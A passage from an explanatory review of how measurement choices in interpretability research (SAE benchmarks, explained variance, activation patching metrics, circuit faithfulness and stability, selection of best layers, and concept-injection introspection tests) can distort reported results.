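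Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended abandoning two of those five metrics. The first, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when guessing a profession, and measures how much of that bias disappears when the researcher deletes the relevant SAE features. The second, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data with known features, the first test also ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

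This weakens SAEBench's evidence but does not overturn it. Matryoshka SAEs also led on three other metrics, although Chanin found two noisier than researchers had assumed and did not audit the third. None of the audited metrics separated SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error did. That may be one reason researchers keep relying on reconstruction error, even though a very stable score can measure the wrong thing.

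### Explained variance and a corrected comparison

Reconstruction error needs a reference point too. Explained variance compares an SAE's squared error with the activations' variance around their mean, so a method that always predicts the mean scores 0. Suppose each activation is a single number, either 9 or 11 with equal frequency, and a method always predicts 10. Its average squared error is 1 and the variance is also 1, so it scores 0. A researcher who forgot to subtract the mean would divide by the average of 81 and 121, which is 101, and report 99%. This mistake changes the reference from always predicting the mean to always predicting zero, much as zero-ablation does for loss.

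Researchers also combine the errors in two ways. If $x_n$ is an activation, $\hat{x}_n$ its reconstruction and $\mu$ the mean, the two definitions of explained variance are

$$1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

One formula for the fraction of variance explained adds up the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean across all activations, then divides the first total by the second and subtracts the result from 1. Another calculates the fraction for each activation separately and averages the results. If two activations lie at squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and their squared errors are 10 and 0.5, the first formula gives about 90% and the second 70%.

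Stefan Heimersheim, co-author of the guide to activation patching, ran into both problems in a weekend experiment he posted on the forum LessWrong, in *StefanHex's Shortform*. SAEs explain most of the variance in a model's activations, and he wanted to know whether this shows that activations are sums of a few features. He compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. This is roughly an SAE that can use only one feature at a time. Using about 4,000 or 16,000 groups on two layers of Pythia-70m, he initially reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched.

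Another researcher, Josh Engels, could not reproduce the numbers. He calculated 60%, but Heimersheim's formula gave 72% because it did not subtract the mean. When Heimersheim corrected the formula, his K-means scores fell by 2.8 to 8.5 percentage points. With 4,096 groups, for example, the score fell from 88.9% to 85.7% in one layer and from 80.4% to 72.0% in the other.

Heimersheim considered this the minor error. The major one was mixing the two definitions. He had calculated the clustering scores with the first but taken the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE results, which used the second. With one definition throughout, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs and below better ones, which often exceed 90%. He withdrew the original claim and concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

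Either definition would have been fine on its own. Across the SAEs he checked, the unexplained fractions under the two definitions were roughly proportional, so both would rank the SAEs in much the same order. He also tried clustering on random data and got a tentative explained variance of 70–85%, but warned that he had not checked that code. If the figure is correct, a high explained variance is weak evidence that activations have any structure to find.

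### How far circuit scores move

For a circuit, the score depends on what it means to switch off the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues describe six decisions that a researcher has to make:

- which units to treat as the model's parts, such as attention heads or single neurons
- whether to cut whole components, individual connections between them, or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activations: zeros, random noise, an average, or activations from another prompt
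- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang's team reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced whole components outside the circuit with averages, taking token positions into account. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with other combinations of these choices, and some put the score above 100% or below 0%. Cutting connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ignoring token positions, tended to lower it. The version closest to what Wang's team had proposed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a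 median score well over 100%.

The score also rose steadily as the team averaged the replacement activations over more prompts. It was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than for those that mention it second ("Mary and John … John").

Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the choice of replacement. One completes the descriptions of arguments in Python code, and its score depended heavily on that choice when the team cut connections. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation in that model with averages makes it pick the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport lowers accuracy to 0%, because those activations encode the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% in that test.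 Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and never claimed a complete circuit.

Miller's team thinks the method of replacing a connection's signal partly defines the task, so they don't recommend a single correct method. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. That connection has to be in the circuit if its signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but it can be left out if the signal is replaced with the identical one from another input. An earlier evaluation had marked three automatic search methods down for missing such connections. When Miller's team used the same kind of replacement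 for the search and for the answer key, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Later papers have tried to define the measurement more precisely. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) scores a circuit by its distance from the full model, so outperforming the model also counts as an error. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the empty circuit as 0, averages before dividing, and tests whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of the same size. *MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, fixes the corrupted prompts and both reference points. It also splits faithfulness into an average score over many circuit sizes and an average distance from 1. If a method's circuits score 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half, the average score is 1.0,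 which looks perfect, but the average distance from 1 is 0.3.

Researchers still disagree about which of the two scores to trust. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) moved the distance results to its appendix, arguing that the distance score penalises a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the average score to find whatever helps the model perform well, and the distance score to explain everything the model does.

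However, scores above 1 can raise the average. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own search method with Matryoshka Attribution, which had the highest average faithfulness but did worst on distance from the full model. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on the benchmark came from scores above 1. This result favors the paper's own method, but other researchers can check it by capping each curve at 1 and measuring the area again.

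## Do the metric and the patching method change which components look important?

Faithfulness scores apply to a finished circuit. To build one, researchers usually start by patching components one at a time and looking for the largest effects. The ranking of components can depend on the scale they use to measure the output, how they corrupt the prompt, and how many layers they patch at once.

### One change on four scales

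Suppose a model has only two tokens to choose from. The probability of the correct one then depends only on the logit difference $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Three patches each raise $d$ by 3, but from different starting points.

| Logit difference | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −3 | +3 | +0.045 | +2.95 | stays second |
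| −1 to 2 | +3 | +0.61 | +1.19 | second to first |
| 2 to 5 | +3 | +0.11 | +0.12 | stays first |

The patches all change the logit difference by the same amount. The patch that starts at a logit difference of −1 changes the probability about fourteen times as much as the one that starts at −6, but the one that starts at −6 changes the log-probability the most. Only one patch changes the rank, because only that patch makes one token overtake another.

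When results are plotted by layer, these metrics can disagree about which layer matters most. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment, in which GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank jumps around layer 15. The probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and the log-probability levels off after that. A reader who saw only the rank curve would place the decisive step two layers earlier than one who saw only the probability curve.

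### What each metric suits

The argument for using logit difference is that each logit is a sum of the components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence about John and Mary, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary", however, depends on the logits the other components produce.

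The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. A component that only signals that a name comes next would raise the probability of "Mary" but leave the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. The main weakness of logit difference is the false positive from the Colosseum example, where damage to the model reduces its preference for the wrong answer. Plotting the two logits separately reveals the false positive, because the correct answer's logit doesn't rise.

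Wiegreffe and colleagues argue for showing probabilities as well. In one of their models, Olmo 7B Instruct, the last layer raises the logits of all tokens. A plot of the correct answer's logit would therefore make that layer's contribution look large, although the probabilities hardly change. A logit difference would avoid this mistake, but it compares only the tokens the researcher has chosen. The logit for "Rome" can be 3 higher than the logit for "Paris" and the model can still write "the" next. Probabilities and ranks show whether the answer is near the top of the whole vocabulary, which determines what the model writes.

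Rank and accuracy are poor metrics for finding important components. Suppose the correct token needs 4 more logits to come first, and four components supply 1.2 each. Patching any one of them alone leaves the rank unchanged, but if three are already patched, the fourth appears to produce the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider discrete metrics better suited to confirming that a finished circuit still gets the answer right.

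Accuracy can also hide changes during training. When Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints from Olmo's training on a simple multiple-choice task, accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The logit gap between the correct letter and the others was still small then, and widened substantially only with much more training. Accuracy is the right measure of when the model acquired the skill, but it would not show the later widening of the gap.

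Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output distribution with a reference distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it responds to any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute compared with running the model. Where the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most.

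### Noise or a different word

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the most direct test of these choices, Zhang and Nanda varied both the metric and the corruption method. One method adds random noise to the vectors for the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The other swaps in a similar word, as in the Colosseum example, so the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda patched clean activations into the corrupted runs on five tasks.

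| Task | Model | Prompts | Noise compared with word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL | 145 pairs | Noise gave a peak 2 to 5 times as high in the middle MLP layers |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 500 | Each method picked out some different attention heads |
| Completing a later year ("from the year 1745 to 17…") | GPT-2 small | 300 | The sets of heads were mostly different |
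| Completing Python documentation | Four-layer attention-only model | 200 | Noise gave messier results, except with probability |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | up to 200 | Word swap gave peaks up to 4 times as sharp for addition and subtraction, and about the same for multiplication |

The arithmetic results show that noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, so a simple correction won't work. Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that noise inflates results. But they suspect that it disrupts the model in ways that no real sentence would, and offer tentative evidence from the indirect-object task.

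In that task, attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. On clean prompts, they give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a word swap, they attend just as strongly to the other name. Adding noise instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a word swap (a normalized score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). With noise, a first-layer head appeared harmful on two of the metrics, although earlier work had found that it helps.

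As with the Colosseum prompts, the choice of corruption also affected what patching could find. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, every combination of metric and corruption missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention of each name, five of the six combinations found all three. But the heads that steer the name movers, most of which had shown up when the second mention was corrupted, disappeared from the results.

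Four heads, two in the year task and two in the documentation task, came out as important under every combination of metric and corruption. Earlier studies had identified all four by other means. Agreement across metrics and corruptions is therefore better evidence than a tall peak under one metric or corruption, but a researcher who reported only the heads that were important under every combination would miss much of the circuit.

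### Why probability misses some heads

GPT-2 small has two "negative" name movers, attention heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With word swaps, they detected both negative heads when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one when they measured it by probability.

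The probability metric missed one head after the word swap because the correct name's average probability was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, almost all of the remaining probability, and patching the missed head produced a drop of 0.022. After noise, the correct name still had a probability of 0.13, which left room for larger drops, and the metric detected both heads.

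To test the explanation, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which cut the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference still detected both.

Dividing by a low probability can also exaggerate an effect. Part of the metric used in an earlier arithmetic study divides the change in the correct answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 99 on that part, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 2. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's extremely sharp peak with this metric and traced much of it to the tiny denominator.

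### Restoring and breaking

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests which components are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests which ones the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can identify different components.

Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B are working. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so restoring components one at a time finds only C. Breaking any of the three stops the answer, so breaking them one at a time finds all three. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring components one at a time finds all three, but breaking them one at a time finds only C, because when either A or B is broken, the other is enough.

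Restoring also tends to make later components look more important. A late component's clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps, so patching it in can restore the answer while the components that did those steps remain corrupted. The resulting plot may show a single late peak even if the computation has several essential stages.

The logit lens can point to yet another layer. In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that patching the residual stream at layer 24 decisively switched the answer letter, but the logit lens showed the largest rises in that letter's score after layers 26 and 29. They suggest that the model needs a few layers to convert the information into a form that the final output step can use. If so, both plots are right, but they locate different steps in producing the answer.

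### Causal tracing and its ten-layer windows

Meng, Bau and colleagues published the best-known patching plots in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to know where a model recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 prompts, which cut GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. They then patched clean activations back in, a procedure they called causal tracing.

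Restoring the whole residual-stream vector at the subject's last token in one layer recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had "generally negligible effects", according to the paper's appendix. For the MLP and attention plots, the team restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, when those layers were centred on layer 17.

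The point at layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's 48 layers. Neighbouring points share nine of their ten layers, so the curve looks smooth even if the effects of single layers vary sharply. If one layer produced the whole effect, the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide.

To test how much patching a window of MLP layers together adds to the measured effect, Zhang and Nanda also patched each layer separately and summed the effects over the same window. With noise as the corruption method and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave a fairly weak peak.

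Patching several layers jointly may have a larger effect than the sum of their separate patches because it stops corrupted information from flowing between the layers in the window. The layers may also perform a step together that none of them can perform alone. Measuring effects in probability can widen the gap further. In the two-token example, one patch that raises the logit difference from −6 to −3 adds 0.045 to the probability. Two such patches together raise the logit difference to 0 and add almost 0.50 to the probability, more than five times the sum of their separate effects. The probability metric can't be the whole explanation, since joint patching typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across the combinations of metric, corruption and window size that Zhang and Nanda tried.

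The windows cast more doubt on the impression of a sharply located memory than on the paper's written claim, which was about a range of middle layers. Meng and colleagues even conjectured that any of those layers could store any given fact. They also had evidence that did not depend on the windows. When they froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream at the lowest layers lost its effect, which suggests that the middle MLPs are necessary for that effect. The plots changed little when they corrupted an additional word, but when they cut the noise to a third, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small to trace anything reliably.

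The claim about the last subject token depends more on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects at that token and divided the sum by the total for the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 in probability but 0.77 in logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference. With word swaps, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

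Researchers still use all these variants. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores ten layers at a time for the same reason as Meng and colleagues. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which traces facts that change over time, measures the probability of the correct answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. If their plots peak in different places, the cause could be the models or the methods.

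### Do the plots show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME, their method for changing a fact by altering the weights of one MLP layer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the tracing plots. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds a stronger effect for the fact being edited.

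"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, using windows of five layers, and edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

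ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, the task most like tracing itself.

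Hase and colleagues do not conclude that the plots are wrong. Tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the model, and an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But a successful edit at one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there, since edits at many other layers succeed too.

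### How much circuits change with the data

Patching every connection, or edge, between a model's components is slow. GPT-2 small alone has more than 32,000 edges. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of patching each edge from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. They average the estimates over many prompts and keep the edges with the highest scores.

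Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are. Even when they computed patching effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. When they used a common gradient estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

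They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap, called the Jaccard index, averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two 20-edge circuits with that overlap would share about 14 edges.

Paraphrased prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.80, but the team did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks. The paraphrasing and resampling averages therefore do not cover the same experiments, and the difference between them may not mean that rewording matters less than resampling.

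Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patch. On the year task, one circuit had an overlap of only 0.09 with the reference circuit, although the two were about equally accurate, each disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The lowest overlap on the indirect-object task was 0.07, but this is weaker evidence of instability. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour well.

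Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports the same kind of overlap but uses three resamples by default. Three resamples are enough to reveal a very unstable circuit, but they give only a rough estimate of the average overlap.

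Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examine a popular method based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and multiplies it by the activation's total change. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ of $K$, and $a_k$ the activation, the two scores are

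$$(a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. It contributes 2 to the output. The usual method gives it a score of 1 because it averages the gradients from both steps, even though the activation changed only in the first. The revised method gives it a score of 2. In tests on four models, circuits from the revised method overlapped at least as much across resampled datasets as those from the usual method.

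### Different circuits, same computation?

Wu and colleagues could not remove the differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase it in countless ways.

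In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why low overlap between circuits isn't enough to conclude that they use different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but repeated searches within one group of words also gave different circuits. Edges found only with one group also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

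To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules used different components, and their tests then found differences in both structure and function.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A new template changes the sentence's structure, which may well require different processing, while a rarer word in the same position may not. Running the circuit from one template on prompts from another would test this. If it works equally well, the low overlap comes more from how the search picks components than from differences in how the model processes the templates.

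Such a test has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many evaluations instead keep every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge. If the search selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the evaluation includes all 100. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

### When KL divergence is too small to compute

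Metric choice can also cause numerical errors. Some circuit searches score an edge by the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output without that edge. Most edges matter little, so the two distributions are usually almost identical. The standard formula then adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, and the rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured this problem in PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses.

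A score counted as wrong if it was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, or off by more than 10%. At the usual 32-bit precision, 19% of edge scores were wrong for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 46% for the year task in the same model, and 59% for the indirect-object task in the larger GPT-2 medium. Most errors were in scores below about one millionth. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same as in an accurate calculation, so a circuit made of the strongest edges would not change, but a search with a very low threshold could keep or drop edges because of rounding.

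At 16-bit precision, which researchers use to save memory, the top of the ranking changed too. In GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges belonged in the top 1,000. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits, with a formula that avoids the cancellation, raised this to 99.9% at the same precision.

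## What happens when only the best layer, model or example is shown?

A search over layers, steering strengths or models usually produces more results than fit in a figure, so researchers often show only the best one. This selection tends to make the result look better than it is, even if the metric and the patching method are sound.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a method has no true effect at any of a model's 32 layers, and each layer's measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected value of the best of $n$ such measurements is

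$$s\,n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The formula adds up the cases in which one measurement lands at $x$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it. For 32 layers, the answer is $2.07s$. The best layer would pass $1.96s$, the usual significance threshold for a single test, about 56% of the time.

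If the researcher also tries five steering strengths at each layer, there are 160 combinations and the expected best rises to about $2.67s$. Correlation between layers lowers the expected best. Neighbouring layers read almost the same residual stream, so an unlucky set of prompts tends to push their scores in the same direction, and an error that all layers share can't make one of them stand out. If every pair of layers has correlation $\rho$, the expected best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected best of the 32 layers at a single steering strength would be $1.03s$.

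The bias also depends on how much the layers' true effects differ. If one layer has a true effect of $10s$ and the rest have none, that layer scores highest despite the noise, and its score is about right on average. The bias is worst when many layers have nearly equal effects, which is also when a claim about the location of the effect is weakest.

Choosing on one part of the data and reporting on another removes the selection bias, as long as the researcher makes every choice on the first part, including the strength and the prompt wording. The estimate is noisier because each half has fewer prompts. Swapping the halves and averaging the two held-out scores recovers some of the lost precision, but if the selected layer differs between the halves, the researcher should not claim to have found *the* layer. The split also has to match the claim. For a claim about concepts in general, the second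 part needs new concepts, because scores on new samples of the same concepts would still reflect any luck in choosing those concepts.

### The dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this in 2009. Studies of emotion and personality had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality test scores. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) objected that neither measurement was reliable enough to expect correlations that high. If two measures have reliabilities $r_x$ and $r_y$, noise limits the expected correlation to $\sqrt{r_x r_y}$, even if the underlying traits are perfectly correlated. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the limit is about 0.75.

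They surveyed the researchers who ran the studies and traced most of the implausible values to one procedure. The researchers had calculated a separate correlation for each of thousands of small volumes of brain, kept those that passed a threshold, and reported their average, using the same data throughout.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were badly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 participants and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation must reach about 0.68 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 passes only if the sample estimate is more than twice that. With 100 participants, the minimum drops to 0.32. An interpretability study that tests each component on 20 prompts and reports only those that pass a strict cutoff will exaggerate effects in the same way.

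In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) thought Vul et al.'s criticism was overstated and unfair to the field's standard statistical tests. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate whether a correlation exists from how large it is. A test that corrects for the number of places searched can validly show that a correlation exists somewhere, even though the value at the highest peak is too large. Likewise, a corrected test over a sweep of layers can show that an effect exists in some layer, even though the value at the best layer is too large.

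### Three steering methods on many more models

Selection can also happen before an experiment starts, when researchers choose which models to study. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier teams had tested these methods on a handful of models.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to get probabilities at an earlier layer, compares them with the final ones, and favours tokens whose probability rose in between. Its developers reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They confirmed that DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. On a second measure, the share of probability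 on true answers, DoLa had originally raised the score from 0.41 to 0.64, but it reached only 0.52 when they added a normalization step missing from the original calculation. Among the other nine models, accuracy rose in one (Pythia, from 23% to 26%), stayed the same in five and fell in three, with the largest fall in Qwen 2 72B, from 44% to 39%. They reported the best settings they found for each model, so the selection effect would have favoured DoLa.

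They suggest that the failures occur because DoLa assumes factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one gives little information about which answer is true.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. After five pairs such as "hot, cold", a model can usually give the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on such prompts. The researcher adds it to one layer while the model processes a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, and it replaces the original activation. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks and counted how many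 combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples. Every row uses the best layer for each combination.

| Method | More than 50% recovered | More than 75% | More than 90% | More than 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

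Even the middle row probably makes the methods look better than they are. For a model with 32 layers, the team scored up to 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads on the same 50 test pairs, so some of the improvement from 20% to 52% is probably luck. The team calls its count optimistic, and the bias works against its conclusion that the methods are unreliable.

The search also undermined the idea behind function vectors, that a small number of heads carries the task. In GPT-J, one of the original models, about ten heads were enough. But in one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming a country's capital did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation into English and the antonym task fit the original idea better. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models tested, but they had high peaks and low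 averages over layers, so a bar showing only the peak would hide how much depends on finding the right layer.

Held-out prompts would not have caught most of this overstatement. DoLa's gain on Llama 7B would probably show up again on new questions, because the difference between Llama 7B and the other models is mostly real. Retesting the best-scoring model shows whether its score was luck, but researchers have to test other models to learn whether its result is typical.

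### Anthropic's introspection experiments

A well-known recent result also depends on using the best layer and injection strength. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he took the model's activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the vector at one layer, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported noticing it before mentioning the word, and stayed coherent.

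He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread across the model's depth, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at a strength of 2 and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where it succeeded on about 20% of trials. A strength of 4 did about as well. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

With 50 trials, a rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so selection could matter. If the true rate were 10% in each of 32 combinations, the highest observed rate would average nearly 20%. But selection can't produce successes if the true rate is zero, and Lindsey later tested the chosen layer and strength again. He reworded the question so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was 18% in 50 new trials. The new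 wording means this was not a strict held-out test, but if the original 20% had been mostly luck, the rate would probably have dropped further. The rate does depend on the model knowing about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

His comparison between models also uses each model's best combination. He subtracted the false alarm rate, measured in a single condition, from the highest rate in the grid, which biases the difference upwards. Base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants, still did not score above zero, so that negative finding is more reliable than the exact ranking of the other models.

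An independent attempt to reproduce the effect in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly available model of that generation, had no successes in 400 trials. It tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps". The main run used only layer 84 of 126, with smaller checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. The number of trials can't make up for testing only two concepts and only late layers.

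### What larger replications found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test with 821 concepts on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B. In Llama, the share of coherent answers that claimed to detect an injection ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. The share that also named the concept correctly ranged from 0.7% to 12.9%, and also peaked at layer 30. The failed replication had tried layer 70 but no layer near 30, so its null result is weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability. However, Lederman and Mahowald graded answers more leniently than Lindsey did.

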